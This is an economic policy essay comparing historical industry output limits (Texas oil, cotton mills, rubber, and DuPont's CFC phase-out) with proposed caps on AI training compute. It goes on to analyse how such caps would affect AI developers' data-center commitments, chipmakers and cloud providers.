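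Texas's limits on oil production stopped restricting anyone in 1972, when demand caught up with what the state could pump. The state set the allowance at 100% of capacity, so no one had to repeal the limits. *Oil Allowable*, a later news script, reports that all-out production was entering its third year.

### Cotton mills in 1933

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 offered industries an exemption from antitrust law. An industry could write a "code of fair competition" that bound every company in it once the president approved. Cotton manufacturers had spent years making more cloth than they could sell profitably, and within weeks they had the first code, which limited production.

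Their trade association, the Cotton-Textile Institute, proposed a 40-hour week for workers and an 80-hour week for machines, a plan designed to raise the industry's profits. Its head wanted the owners of 20 million of the industry's 30 million spindles to sign up before he went to President Roosevelt, but at first he could get only 10 million, the magazine Time reported. Owners who hadn't signed weren't necessarily opposed. When the code took effect on July 17, it covered 77% of the industry, according to the newspaper report *Complete Regulation of American Industries*.

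The code set no quotas for individual companies. A mill that had been running two 55-hour shifts a week lost 27% of its machine time, while a mill with a single 48-hour shift could still add 32 hours. The limit on hours therefore worked like a common ceiling, and the busiest mills gave up the most. But the code also provided for a certificate that mills would need before installing machines, other than replacements. Existing mills could keep the machines they had, while a newcomer would need permission to install any.

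The code also abolished child labor in the mills and set a minimum wage of $13 a week in the North and $12 in the South, so reformers had good reasons to support it whatever they thought of its limits on machine hours. Yandle's moral supporters and profit-seekers were both backing the same code.

Roosevelt had approved the code on condition that it lapse after four months unless he renewed it. *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) records that within a week the industry asked him to remove that condition. The companies had tried and failed for years to control output voluntarily, and they evidently didn't want the code to be temporary.

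The eighty-hour limit on machines was too high to end the surplus. By about the turn of the year, the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* listed additional, temporary limits for makers of wide bed sheeting, fine goods and carded yarn. Makers of tire yarns and fabrics sought further exemption from the limit on machine hours, presumably because they had orders to fill, but the agency turned them down. Mills got around the limit mainly by producing more per hour, either by running machines faster or by giving each worker more of them to tend. Workers called this the "stretch-out," and it became one of the grievances behind a national textile strike in 1934. The code ended in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the system of industry codes.

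### Rubber in 1934

Rubber growers had excess capacity that was especially hard to get rid of. A rubber tree takes about six years to start producing, so trees planted in the boom of the mid-1920s matured just as the Depression was reducing car sales. The price reached a record low in 1932. Britain had limited exports from its colonies in the 1920s, but Dutch growers expanded and took much of the market. This time British and Dutch growers and their governments wanted an agreement that covered nearly all producers.

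France, Britain, India, the Netherlands and Siam signed the International Rubber Regulation Agreement on May 7, 1934. Its committee represented 98% of the world's rubber producers, according to Time. Each territory had a basic quota, and the committee decided what percentage of it growers could export. The Wanganui Chronicle's *A Gradual Reduction* (1934) reported that the committee allowed 100% in June and July 1934 and then reduced the figure every two months until it reached 70% in December. That averages 87% over the seven months. The agreement also banned nearly all new planting, which mattered more in the long run because it limited how much rubber anyone could produce in the 1940s.

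According to *The Most Modern Way*, a history of Malayan rubber during the Depression, economists writing in the 1940s denounced the agreement as an imperial plot to protect investors in Europe. Later historians agreed that its main purpose and main success was to freeze the shares of European investors and Malay smallholders at their 1934 levels. Smallholders needed little capital to plant trees and could have kept expanding without the agreement. Of the four limits, this was the closest to an own-base cap, and it protected the established estates in the way critics of AI companies fear.

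The agreement controlled prices less well. In spring 1937 rubber rose above 25 cents a pound for the first time since 1929, and the committee raised the export quota for the second half of the year to 90%. Demand then fell by about a quarter, and the price dropped to 14 cents. Growers could also expand legally despite the planting ban, because it limited the number of trees but not the yield of each tree. The estates invested in research and better trees, much as AI developers under a cap would invest in better algorithms. The agreement lost most of its purpose in 1942, when Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

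### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont fought limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than ten years and then supported them. CFCs were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Because the company and the product stayed the same, its reversal helps show which conditions made it want a limit.

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. American consumer brands began to drop CFC aerosols the next year, and federal restrictions followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, found that this left American manufacturers with too much capacity and kept the real price of CFCs flat for over a decade. DuPont still opposed further limits, contrary to what the oil and rubber cases would suggest. When the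 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions in 1980, the company helped organize an industry alliance to fight them. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. But the substitutes were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

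DuPont changed its position in 1986, the year after British scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Its scientists calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and its officials came to think that strict American regulation was inevitable. A limit had also become commercially attractive. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them, but there would be a market for them only if governments made CFCs scarce.

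People still disagree about how much each reason counted. DuPont said in its 1986 position statement that it had opposed earlier regulation because there was time to wait for the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give weight to science and politics but think the company's economic interests helped shape the treaty. According to Smith (1998), DuPont lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for more aggressive reductions than governments had planned. That is hard to reconcile with its chairman's statement in March 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, a business worth $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company seems to have wanted a limit that gave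 it time to change products, and to have resisted faster cuts until the evidence became overwhelming.

European producers resisted longer. They suspected DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes, and at first they would accept only a limit that let output keep growing. Atochem of France opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, required countries to cut CFC production by half within about a decade.

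In the United States, the EPA grandfathered the five domestic producers and the importers, giving them free, tradable permits in proportion to their 1986 output. The agency soon worried that producers would gain too much. It estimated that the cuts could raise prices enough to bring them $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. A DuPont manager replied that the company expected no windfall and that charging for permits would delay substitutes.

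The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) recommended selling the permits at auction. The staff also worried that a producer might hoard permits to keep prices up, and suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign them. But it was unclear whether the EPA could lawfully hold an auction. Hembra (1989), in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, a statement from Congress's audit office, warned that the country might fail to comply with the treaty if a court struck down the auction, and thought Congress should settle the matter.

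Congress chose to tax ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax started in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, and the base rate reached $5.35 by 1995. It raised $757 million in 1993, more than DuPont's yearly CFC sales before the phase-out, though it covered other companies and chemicals too. In *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, a report from the tax authorities, Boroshok explains that the limits on production would have raised prices anyway and that the tax took revenue that would otherwise have gone to producers. A government can therefore give permits to established companies and still recover much of the permits' value, even if it decides to do so only after the limit is in place.

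The high price also attracted smugglers. A customs agent in Miami said that more CFCs were smuggled through the city than anything except drugs, according to ACHR News, a trade paper for the air-conditioning industry. Companies legally stockpiled between 90 million and 150 million pounds before American production ended at the start of 1996. DuPont's new market was smaller than it had hoped, because electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for its substitute and Congress restricted some of the replacement chemicals. The large producers still did better than small ones, which could not afford to develop substitutes.

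### When a surplus leads companies to want a limit

All four industries had excess capacity and weak prices, but these conditions do not fully explain which companies supported limits, because companies facing the same surplus often took opposite sides.

| Company or group | Surplus or weak prices | What the company could expect from a limit | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large East Texas producers, 1931 | Severe | Higher prices and less drainage of their land | Mostly for |
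| Small East Texas operators, 1931 | Severe | Higher prices but a smaller share of the oil | Mostly against, until prices collapsed |
| British and Dutch rubber growers, 1934 | Severe | Higher prices and protection from new planting | For |
| DuPont, 1980–85 | Moderate | Lost sales and no substitute that customers would buy | Against |
| DuPont, from 1986 | Moderate | A market for more expensive substitutes | For |
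| Atochem, until 1987 | Less than in the US | Lost sales and a rival that might be ahead in substitutes | Against |

During a surplus, companies tended to support a limit when they expected higher prices or new products to be worth more than the sales they would give up. Their support depended heavily on how the government divided the quotas. In the late 1950s, after two decades of rules that favored small producers, independent oil producers in Texas asked for deeper cuts. Time reported that the state responded by letting wells run only nine days a month, its lowest rate ever.

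These cases may still make support look more common than it is, because in each of them a government eventually adopted a limit. Historians have less to write about when an industry with a surplus never asked for a limit, or asked and failed. In March 2020, for example, when the pandemic had destroyed demand for fuel, two oil companies, Pioneer and Parsley, asked Texas to bring back prorationing. Prices were collapsing for every producer in the state. ExxonMobil and other large producers still opposed the request, and the state dismissed it on May 5 (Sigler and Shelton 2020). A large company with low production costs and plenty of cash can expect to outlast weaker rivals, and a limit would help keep those rivals in business.

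Companies also cared about who else the limit would bind. The rubber agreement had to include the Dutch because the earlier British scheme had failed without them. DuPont's support for the ozone treaty depended on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage from it. East Texas quotas did little while oil pumped in excess of them could cross state lines. If AI developers think the same way, American developers would be unlikely to support a cap that applied only to them, unless they thought they were far enough ahead of Chinese companies not to care.

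### AI computing in late 2026

The leading AI developers are probably short of computing power in late 2026, whereas oil companies and rubber growers sought limits when they faced a surplus. According to Epoch AI's figures, these developers have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and a company with many idle chips would not normally compete so hard for new ones.

Companies in a race might keep adding capacity despite a surplus, however. East Texas companies kept drilling 110 wells a week into a field that already produced far too much, because each company gained from drilling even as the industry lost. AI companies also commit money long before a data center opens, so heavy spending now reflects earlier forecasts of demand, which could all be wrong. The share of chips standing idle and the price of renting older chips would be better evidence of whether there is a surplus.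 Rents fall even in a balanced market, because new chips keep getting better. At the recent rate of improvement, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by about a third a year. A much faster fall would suggest a surplus.

Competition from cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3 puts pressure on the prices developers can charge. But a company facing falling prices can still need every chip it can get, especially if lower prices bring in more customers.

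Even if a surplus did appear, a growth cap would be an odd thing for developers to ask for. Oil quotas raised the price of oil by reducing the amount for sale. A cap on training would probably increase the amount of inference for sale, because companies would move chips from training to serving customers. In a surplus, that would push prices down further. Companies with too many chips would sooner want limits on new data centers, like the ban on planting rubber trees or the certificates for new looms. Developers would have more reason to support a cap on training during a shortage of chips, because customers would then pay for whatever computing power the cap released.

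DuPont's reason for supporting a limit could in principle apply during a shortage, but it requires a product that sells well only when the older one is scarce. Small, efficient AI models don't fit, because customers already buy them for their low price. A closer match would be a more expensive model that its developer had tested and secured much more thoroughly than a rival's, but that customers passed over because the rival's was more capable. A developer with such a model might well want a law that limited raw capability if it expected rivals to take years to match its testing and security. No leading developer has an obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes today.

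AI companies are more likely to share DuPont's expectation of stricter rules than any other part of its situation. DuPont accepted a slow international phase-out partly because it expected a faster American one. If Congress came close to passing a fixed ceiling or a ban on more capable models, leading developers could lobby for a cap that let training runs grow by 1.6 times a year, whether or not they had chips to spare.

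## How data-center commitments give developers reasons to oppose a cap

The leading developers' data-center commitments give them a reason to oppose a binding cap, but they would probably lose less from one than the headline sums suggest. Those sums include both money a company must pay and money it only hopes to spend, and developers can use chips bought for training for other work.

### Money spent, money owed and money announced

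Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). By the end of September the four had together spent more than $515 billion. They have mostly not given figures for 2027 yet, but Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market."

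Next year's increase is partly an ambition, which a company can drop at little cost. Money already spent can't be recovered with or without a cap, but a cap could make the data centers it bought less valuable. A cap would hurt a company most where it has signed contracts, because it would still have to pay and might not get the use it wanted.

Alphabet has the largest contractual total. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts the sum at $1.08 trillion, extending past 2031. Only part of this total depends on how large Google's own training runs can be, because it includes energy and inventory, and Google rents much of its computing power to other companies. Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not started, according to Sean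 (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

OpenAI's best-known spending figure is mostly an ambition. Its Stargate project is a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL. OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until next year, so it has not had to publish a prospectus separating its firm contracts from its plans.

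SpaceX both develops AI models and rents out data-center capacity. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it was training its Grok 5 model at the Colossus II data center and renting capacity there and at an older site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Either side could end the original agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can't count on most of that money.

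### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's commitments are the best documented because it sold shares to the public in November. They totaled $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments a week earlier was conditional or came with termination rights, leaving roughly $680 billion that is hard to escape. The total does not include a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

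The firmest contracts are with the big cloud providers. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Sean reports that Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it or fails to deliver capacity. Under these terms, a law limiting Anthropic's training would probably not excuse it from paying. Anthropic also owes about $161 billion on largely non-cancelable leases for equipment connected to the chip designer Broadcom.

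Anthropic can comfortably afford the next year. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, and its offering raised another $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). But its existing commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The contracts therefore make sense only if sales keep growing fast.

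Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its bills. The Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts all came later.

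### Debt, aging chips and share prices

Other investors also have money at stake in the data centers. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. The other owners must finance about $33 billion and recover it mainly from Meta's rent. Anthropic has a similar plan for dedicated data centers. Partners would find the land and power and run the sites, and suppliers may provide financing, including up to $42 billion from Broadcom.

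Lenders to such projects can usually take over the data center if the tenant stops paying. That protects them when one tenant fails and others want the space, but much less against a cap, which would reduce demand for training capacity everywhere at once. Lenders who feared a cap would charge higher interest rates before it took effect, and an extra percentage point on $33 billion costs $330 million a year. Borrowing has already become more expensive for AI companies, according to Ortutay, though Anthropic's debt of $6.2 billion is small compared with its leases.

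Waiting for a cap to loosen is also expensive, because chips age quickly. A Texas oil company that obeyed its quota could leave oil underground and sell it in a later year. But Alphabet expects servers to last six years, so one that sits idle for two loses a third of its working life. At the recent rate of improvement, it would then have to compete with new chips that provide 2.2 times as much computing per dollar.

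Share prices give developers another reason to oppose a cap. At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales. A 10% fall would cost shareholders $150 billion, almost twice what the offering raised. Those shareholders include the founders and many employees, whose support Anthropic would need to lobby for a cap. Such losses can happen quickly. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value after its October results, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

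Part of Anthropic's valuation depends on research that a cap is supposed to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic added to its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Investors could see that disclosure as a warning or as a reason to buy.

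Anthropic's list of risks also contains reasons to want a cap. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1*). The law therefore allows them to accept a costly cap but doesn't require them to, and Anthropic would still have to pay Google and Amazon.

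### A $41 billion campus

Suppose one company builds a campus for $41 billion, the expected cost of the Louisiana and Texas projects together. (If that figure covers only buildings, with chips extra, the dollar amounts below are too low, but the break-even prices don't change.) Assume the company divides its spending as Alphabet did in the third quarter, with 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centers. The servers last six years. Alphabet expects its data-center assets to last between 7 and 40 years, so take 20. Yearly depreciation, the part of the cost that wears out each year, is then

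(0.65 × 41)/6 + (0.35 × 41)/20 ≈ 4.4 + 0.7 ≈ $5.2 billion.

Published estimates of how much of the campus the company would use for training vary widely. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, which would put research at 80% of the total. Those two figures can't both be right. They add up to $12.1 billion, and Anthropic's computing bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion. That would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, when its total operating expenses were about $6.4 billion. If the $9.7 billion was the whole computing bill for the half-year, research took about 75%.

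Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. All these figures include thousands of experiments that a cap on the largest runs would not affect. Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models. That share is closer to what a growth cap would affect, but it describes the whole industry, and the forecast is more than a year old.

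In this example, the company plans to use 40% of the campus for its largest training runs, 30% for experiments and 30% for customers. If the campus opens two years after a cap limiting growth to a factor of 1.6 a year takes effect, the largest permitted run will be about a tenth of the size the company planned for. That would free about 90% of the training capacity, or 36% of the campus, for other uses. Depreciation on that part of the campus is $1.9 billion a year.

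Once the company owns the chips, selling inference at any price above the cost of power and staff is better than leaving them idle. To be no worse off than it would have been without the cap, it has to do better than that. The sales must replace what the training would have earned, and also make up for lower prices on the inference it was already going to sell, since it now has 2.2 times as much to offer. The break-even price is

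*P* = (*s* × *r* + *f* × *m*)/(*s* + *f*).

Here *s* is the share of the campus that would have served customers anyway, and *f* is the share the cap frees. For each dollar of depreciation, inference would have earned *r* and the lost training would have earned *m*. Running costs are similar for both uses, so they drop out. The break-even price is therefore the average value of the two uses, weighted by the capacity in each.

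Suppose inference would have earned $4 for each dollar of depreciation. That may be low, since Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for customers.

| Value of the lost training, per dollar of depreciation | Break-even price of inference | Change from the original $4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.36 | Can fall 41% |
| $2 | $2.91 | Can fall 27% |
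| $4 | $4.00 | Cannot fall |
| $6 | $5.09 | Must rise 27% |

Whether the price stays high enough depends on how much more customers buy as it falls. If they buy 2% more for each 1% cut, the company has to cut the price by about a third to sell 2.2 times as much inference. It then comes out ahead in the top row and behind in the others. If they buy 3% more for each 1% cut, the price has to fall by only 23%, and the company also comes out slightly ahead in the second row.

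But a company in either of those rows should already have moved chips from training to serving customers, even without a cap. Companies that train this heavily presumably think training is worth more than that. A binding cap would therefore almost certainly make a well-run company's own campus less valuable to it, and the company could gain overall only if the cap also held back its rivals or reduced its later costs.

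It could instead rent the spare chips to another developer, as SpaceX does. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the older SpaceX site at more than 220,000 chips, which would make Anthropic's rent about $7.80 per chip-hour. The true price must be lower, because the contract also covers capacity at Colossus II. A cap on everyone's training would lower the price further, since other developers would also have spare chips to rent out.

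### Why the loss could be small

The best reply to this argument is that the companies make their money from inference, which a cap on training would not limit. Anthropic currently has too little computing power to serve its customers. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half its computing bill, on compute under short-term commitments, which helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. At least in late 2026, then, Anthropic could replace some of this expensive compute with its own chips that a cap freed from training.

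A cap could also let each model earn money for longer. If a model costs $2 billion to train (again an illustrative figure) and a better one replaces it after six months, the developer has to earn back about $333 million a month. If the model stays competitive for a year, that falls to about $167 million. Slower improvement by rivals would also reduce the pressure to cut prices. Price cuts that came with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Developers would get these benefits only if the cap also bound their rivals, as in the contest model, and if better algorithms didn't make the old model obsolete anyway.

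The savings on future spending are potentially the largest, since the cost of the biggest permitted run would hardly rise from year to year, but they come late. A cap that began in 2027 would save Anthropic little of the $70.7 billion it already owes for that year, while one that began in 2031 would affect capacity it has mostly not yet bought. Companies that fear stranded data centers should therefore care a lot about the starting date. Two or three years' notice would let them redesign buildings and negotiate exits, which would make a cap much easier to accept. It would also give them time to train as large a model as they could before the cap took effect.

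Demand could weaken too. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that growth would be "limited principally by the availability of compute," but a company about to sell shares has reason to be optimistic about demand. If several developers moved a third of their chips to inference in the same year, today's compute shortage might not last.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

Companies can earn money from compute they don't use for training, and AI Futures Project designed one of its proposals around this. In August 2026 it suggested requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure what the models could do and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

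Companies could try to pass off ordinary research as safety work, and regulators would have trouble telling the two apart. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. The minimum share of compute for safety work would start at around 5% and rise to 25% only once the arrangement was producing more safety research than new capabilities. Companies could also donate this compute to outside safety groups.

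Serving customers would take 70% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill of $9.9 billion, or $6.9 billion, compared with perhaps $2.5 billion if about 25% serves them now. The company would have almost three times as much inference to sell. The safety share would cost about $2.5 billion a quarter, or 15% of revenue, and earn nothing directly. Whether Anthropic gained overall would depend mostly on whether it could sell the extra inference without a steep fall in price.

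If a company couldn't find enough customers, a rule reserving at least 70% of the compute it uses for them would hurt it more than a growth cap does. A company with 100 units of compute and customers for only 50 could use no more than 71 units in total, leaving 29 idle. Under a growth cap, it could at least run experiments on those 29. But the reserved shares have one clear advantage for a company with large contracts. They grow with its total compute, so every new data center still adds something to its research.

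AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would also improve capabilities, by about as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities. It criticizes its own proposal because fixed shares of compute would provide most of the extra time while AI is relatively weak, when time matters less. It would eventually prefer a limit on the risk each company may create, judged by independent assessors. Companies and their lenders would find it much harder to plan a data center around that limit than around fixed shares.

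### Which developers have the most to lose

The ranking below is based on each developer's exposure relative to the losses it could absorb. A ranking by the size of commitments alone would put Alphabet first.

| Rank | Developer | Main exposure | What would soften the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | Heavy losses and a need for new investors | Large demand for inference; partners share Stargate's costs |
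| 2 | Anthropic | $900.9 billion of commitments, about 13 times its yearly sales | Plenty of cash; a shortage of compute for customers |
| 3 | SpaceX | Owns chips whose main known tenant can leave at 90 days' notice | Rockets and satellites |
| 4 | Meta | An expensive AI product that does not yet make a profit | Advertising profits |
| 5 | Alphabet | $1.08 trillion of commitments | Cloud customers, advertising and long contracts with tenants |

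OpenAI's place at the top is partly a guess, because its firm contracts are not public. Augment cites a report that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin near −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. A company losing that much relies on investors who expect it to grow, and OpenAI has no older business to support it. Anthropic owes more than it could pay without growing, but its operating results have been close to break-even since the spring.

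SpaceX could lose business from Anthropic under a cap. If the law freed some of Anthropic's own training capacity, the SpaceX agreements would be among the easiest for Anthropic to cancel. SpaceX would then get back the chips it had committed to Anthropic, while the cap also limited what it could train on them.

Meta would have the least profitable use for spare capacity. It says its AI product, Muse, is still very expensive to run, and it expects Muse to become profitable only after large gains in efficiency and more revenue. Meta and Alphabet could both absorb the loss for years, even though Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but a cap would affect them mainly as suppliers of computing power to others.

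A rule that reserved 70% of compute for outside customers would change the ranking. Anthropic would probably fall, because it already has more customers than it can easily serve. Meta would rise, unless the law counted its own apps as customers. SpaceX's position would depend on whether the law counted chips that Anthropic rented from it and used for training as serving an outside customer or as research.

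## Chipmakers, cloud providers and electric utilities

A cap would also affect the companies that sell developers chips, computing capacity and electricity, but it would not hurt all of them. For example, a rule that stops a chipmaker from selling new chips can make the chips a cloud provider already owns more valuable.

### New chips and chips already installed

A chipmaker earns money from a chip once, when it sells it, while the buyer earns money from it for about six years by renting it out or running models on it. A limit on the total AI computing power that companies may own, such as AI Futures Project's permits to build compute, reduces the number of new chips anyone can buy. A moratorium on new data centers would work in much the same way. Customers would then compete for existing chips, and rents would rise. A limit on training alone lets companies keep buying chips but takes away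 one use for them. Owners would offer the spare chips to other customers, and rents would fall.

Suppose companies own 10 million AI chips that each rent for $10,000 a year. Without a limit, they would buy another 5 million next year at $30,000 each, and demand would grow just enough to keep the rent steady. The largest training runs would use 6 million of the 15 million chips. Suppose also that customers want 2% more chips for each 1% cut in rent. The table compares two policies. A limit on total compute allows only 1 million new chips, while a training cap cuts the chips used in the largest runs from 6 million to 3 million.

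| | No limit | Limit on total compute | Training cap, orders already firm | Training cap, buyers can cut orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips sold | 5 million | 1 million | 5 million | 2 million |
| Chipmakers' sales | $150 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion | $60 billion |
| Yearly rent per chip | $10,000 | $11,700 | $8,700 | $10,000 |
| Yearly rent on the original 10 million chips | $100 billion | $117 billion | $87 billion | $100 billion |

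The limit on total compute would cut chipmakers' sales by 80% and raise the income from existing chips by 17%. Even if chipmakers raised their prices as much as rents rose, they would take in only about $35 billion.

The training cap would hurt chip owners if buyers couldn't cancel their orders. If buyers could cancel, they would buy 3 million fewer chips, the rent on chips would stay the same, and chipmakers would take the whole loss. The cap would therefore probably hurt owners first and chipmakers later, as existing contracts ran out.

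These results depend on how strongly customers respond to price. If they want only 1% more chips for each 1% cut in rent, the limit on total compute raises rents by 36%, and the training cap with firm orders lowers them by 25%. That fall might be smaller in late 2026, because developers such as Anthropic are short of compute for their customers. If a cloud provider has rented out its chips at a fixed price until 2031, the tenant, not the provider, benefits from higher rents until then.

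### What Nvidia sells and to whom

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, depends almost entirely on new sales. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that (93%) came from data centers. It expects total revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that starts early in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand* (2026).

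A limit on total compute could end that growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the total amount installed has grown at the same rate, and a law then limited its growth to 1.6 times a year, chipmakers could sell only 40% as much computing power in the first year as they would have without the law. That is also exactly as much as they sold the year before. If the price of computing kept falling by a third a year, their revenue would fall by a third too. (This leaves out replacements for worn-out chips, which the law might allow.)

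Nvidia also has $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. The goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate the commitments would last more than three years, so they make sense only if sales grow quickly. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

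A few buyers provide much of Nvidia's revenue. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of it in the six months to July 26, as EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports. Nvidia did not name the customer that accounted for 16% of revenue in the second quarter of that period. A direct customer can be a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else, so these shares don't show who ends up using the chips. Nvidia's own breakdown of its data-center sales, which secwatch.observer also gives, is a better guide. The largest cloud and internet companies, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion in the October quarter, 56% of the total. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

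A training cap would not forbid any of these sales. Nvidia would lose only if its customers wanted fewer chips once they couldn't use them for bigger training runs. It might also face more competition, because one of its strengths is closely linking the thousands of chips that very large training runs need, while finished models can run on a wider range of hardware. But if demand for inference kept growing quickly, Nvidia could still sell everything it made.

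### Nvidia's fights over export rules

Nvidia has lobbied mostly over where it may sell chips. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Supporters tried to add the rule to the annual defense bill. A December 2025 opinion column in BusinessWorld, *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, says the industry successfully lobbied to remove such a clause, and that this opened the way for the US to allow exports of more powerful Nvidia chips to China.

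The clause would have decided who got Nvidia's chips first without limiting how many it could sell. Since American companies wanted more chips than they could get, Nvidia would probably have lost few sales in the short run. The clause would also have helped many of Nvidia's customers, which shows that chipmakers and cloud providers don't always want the same rules.

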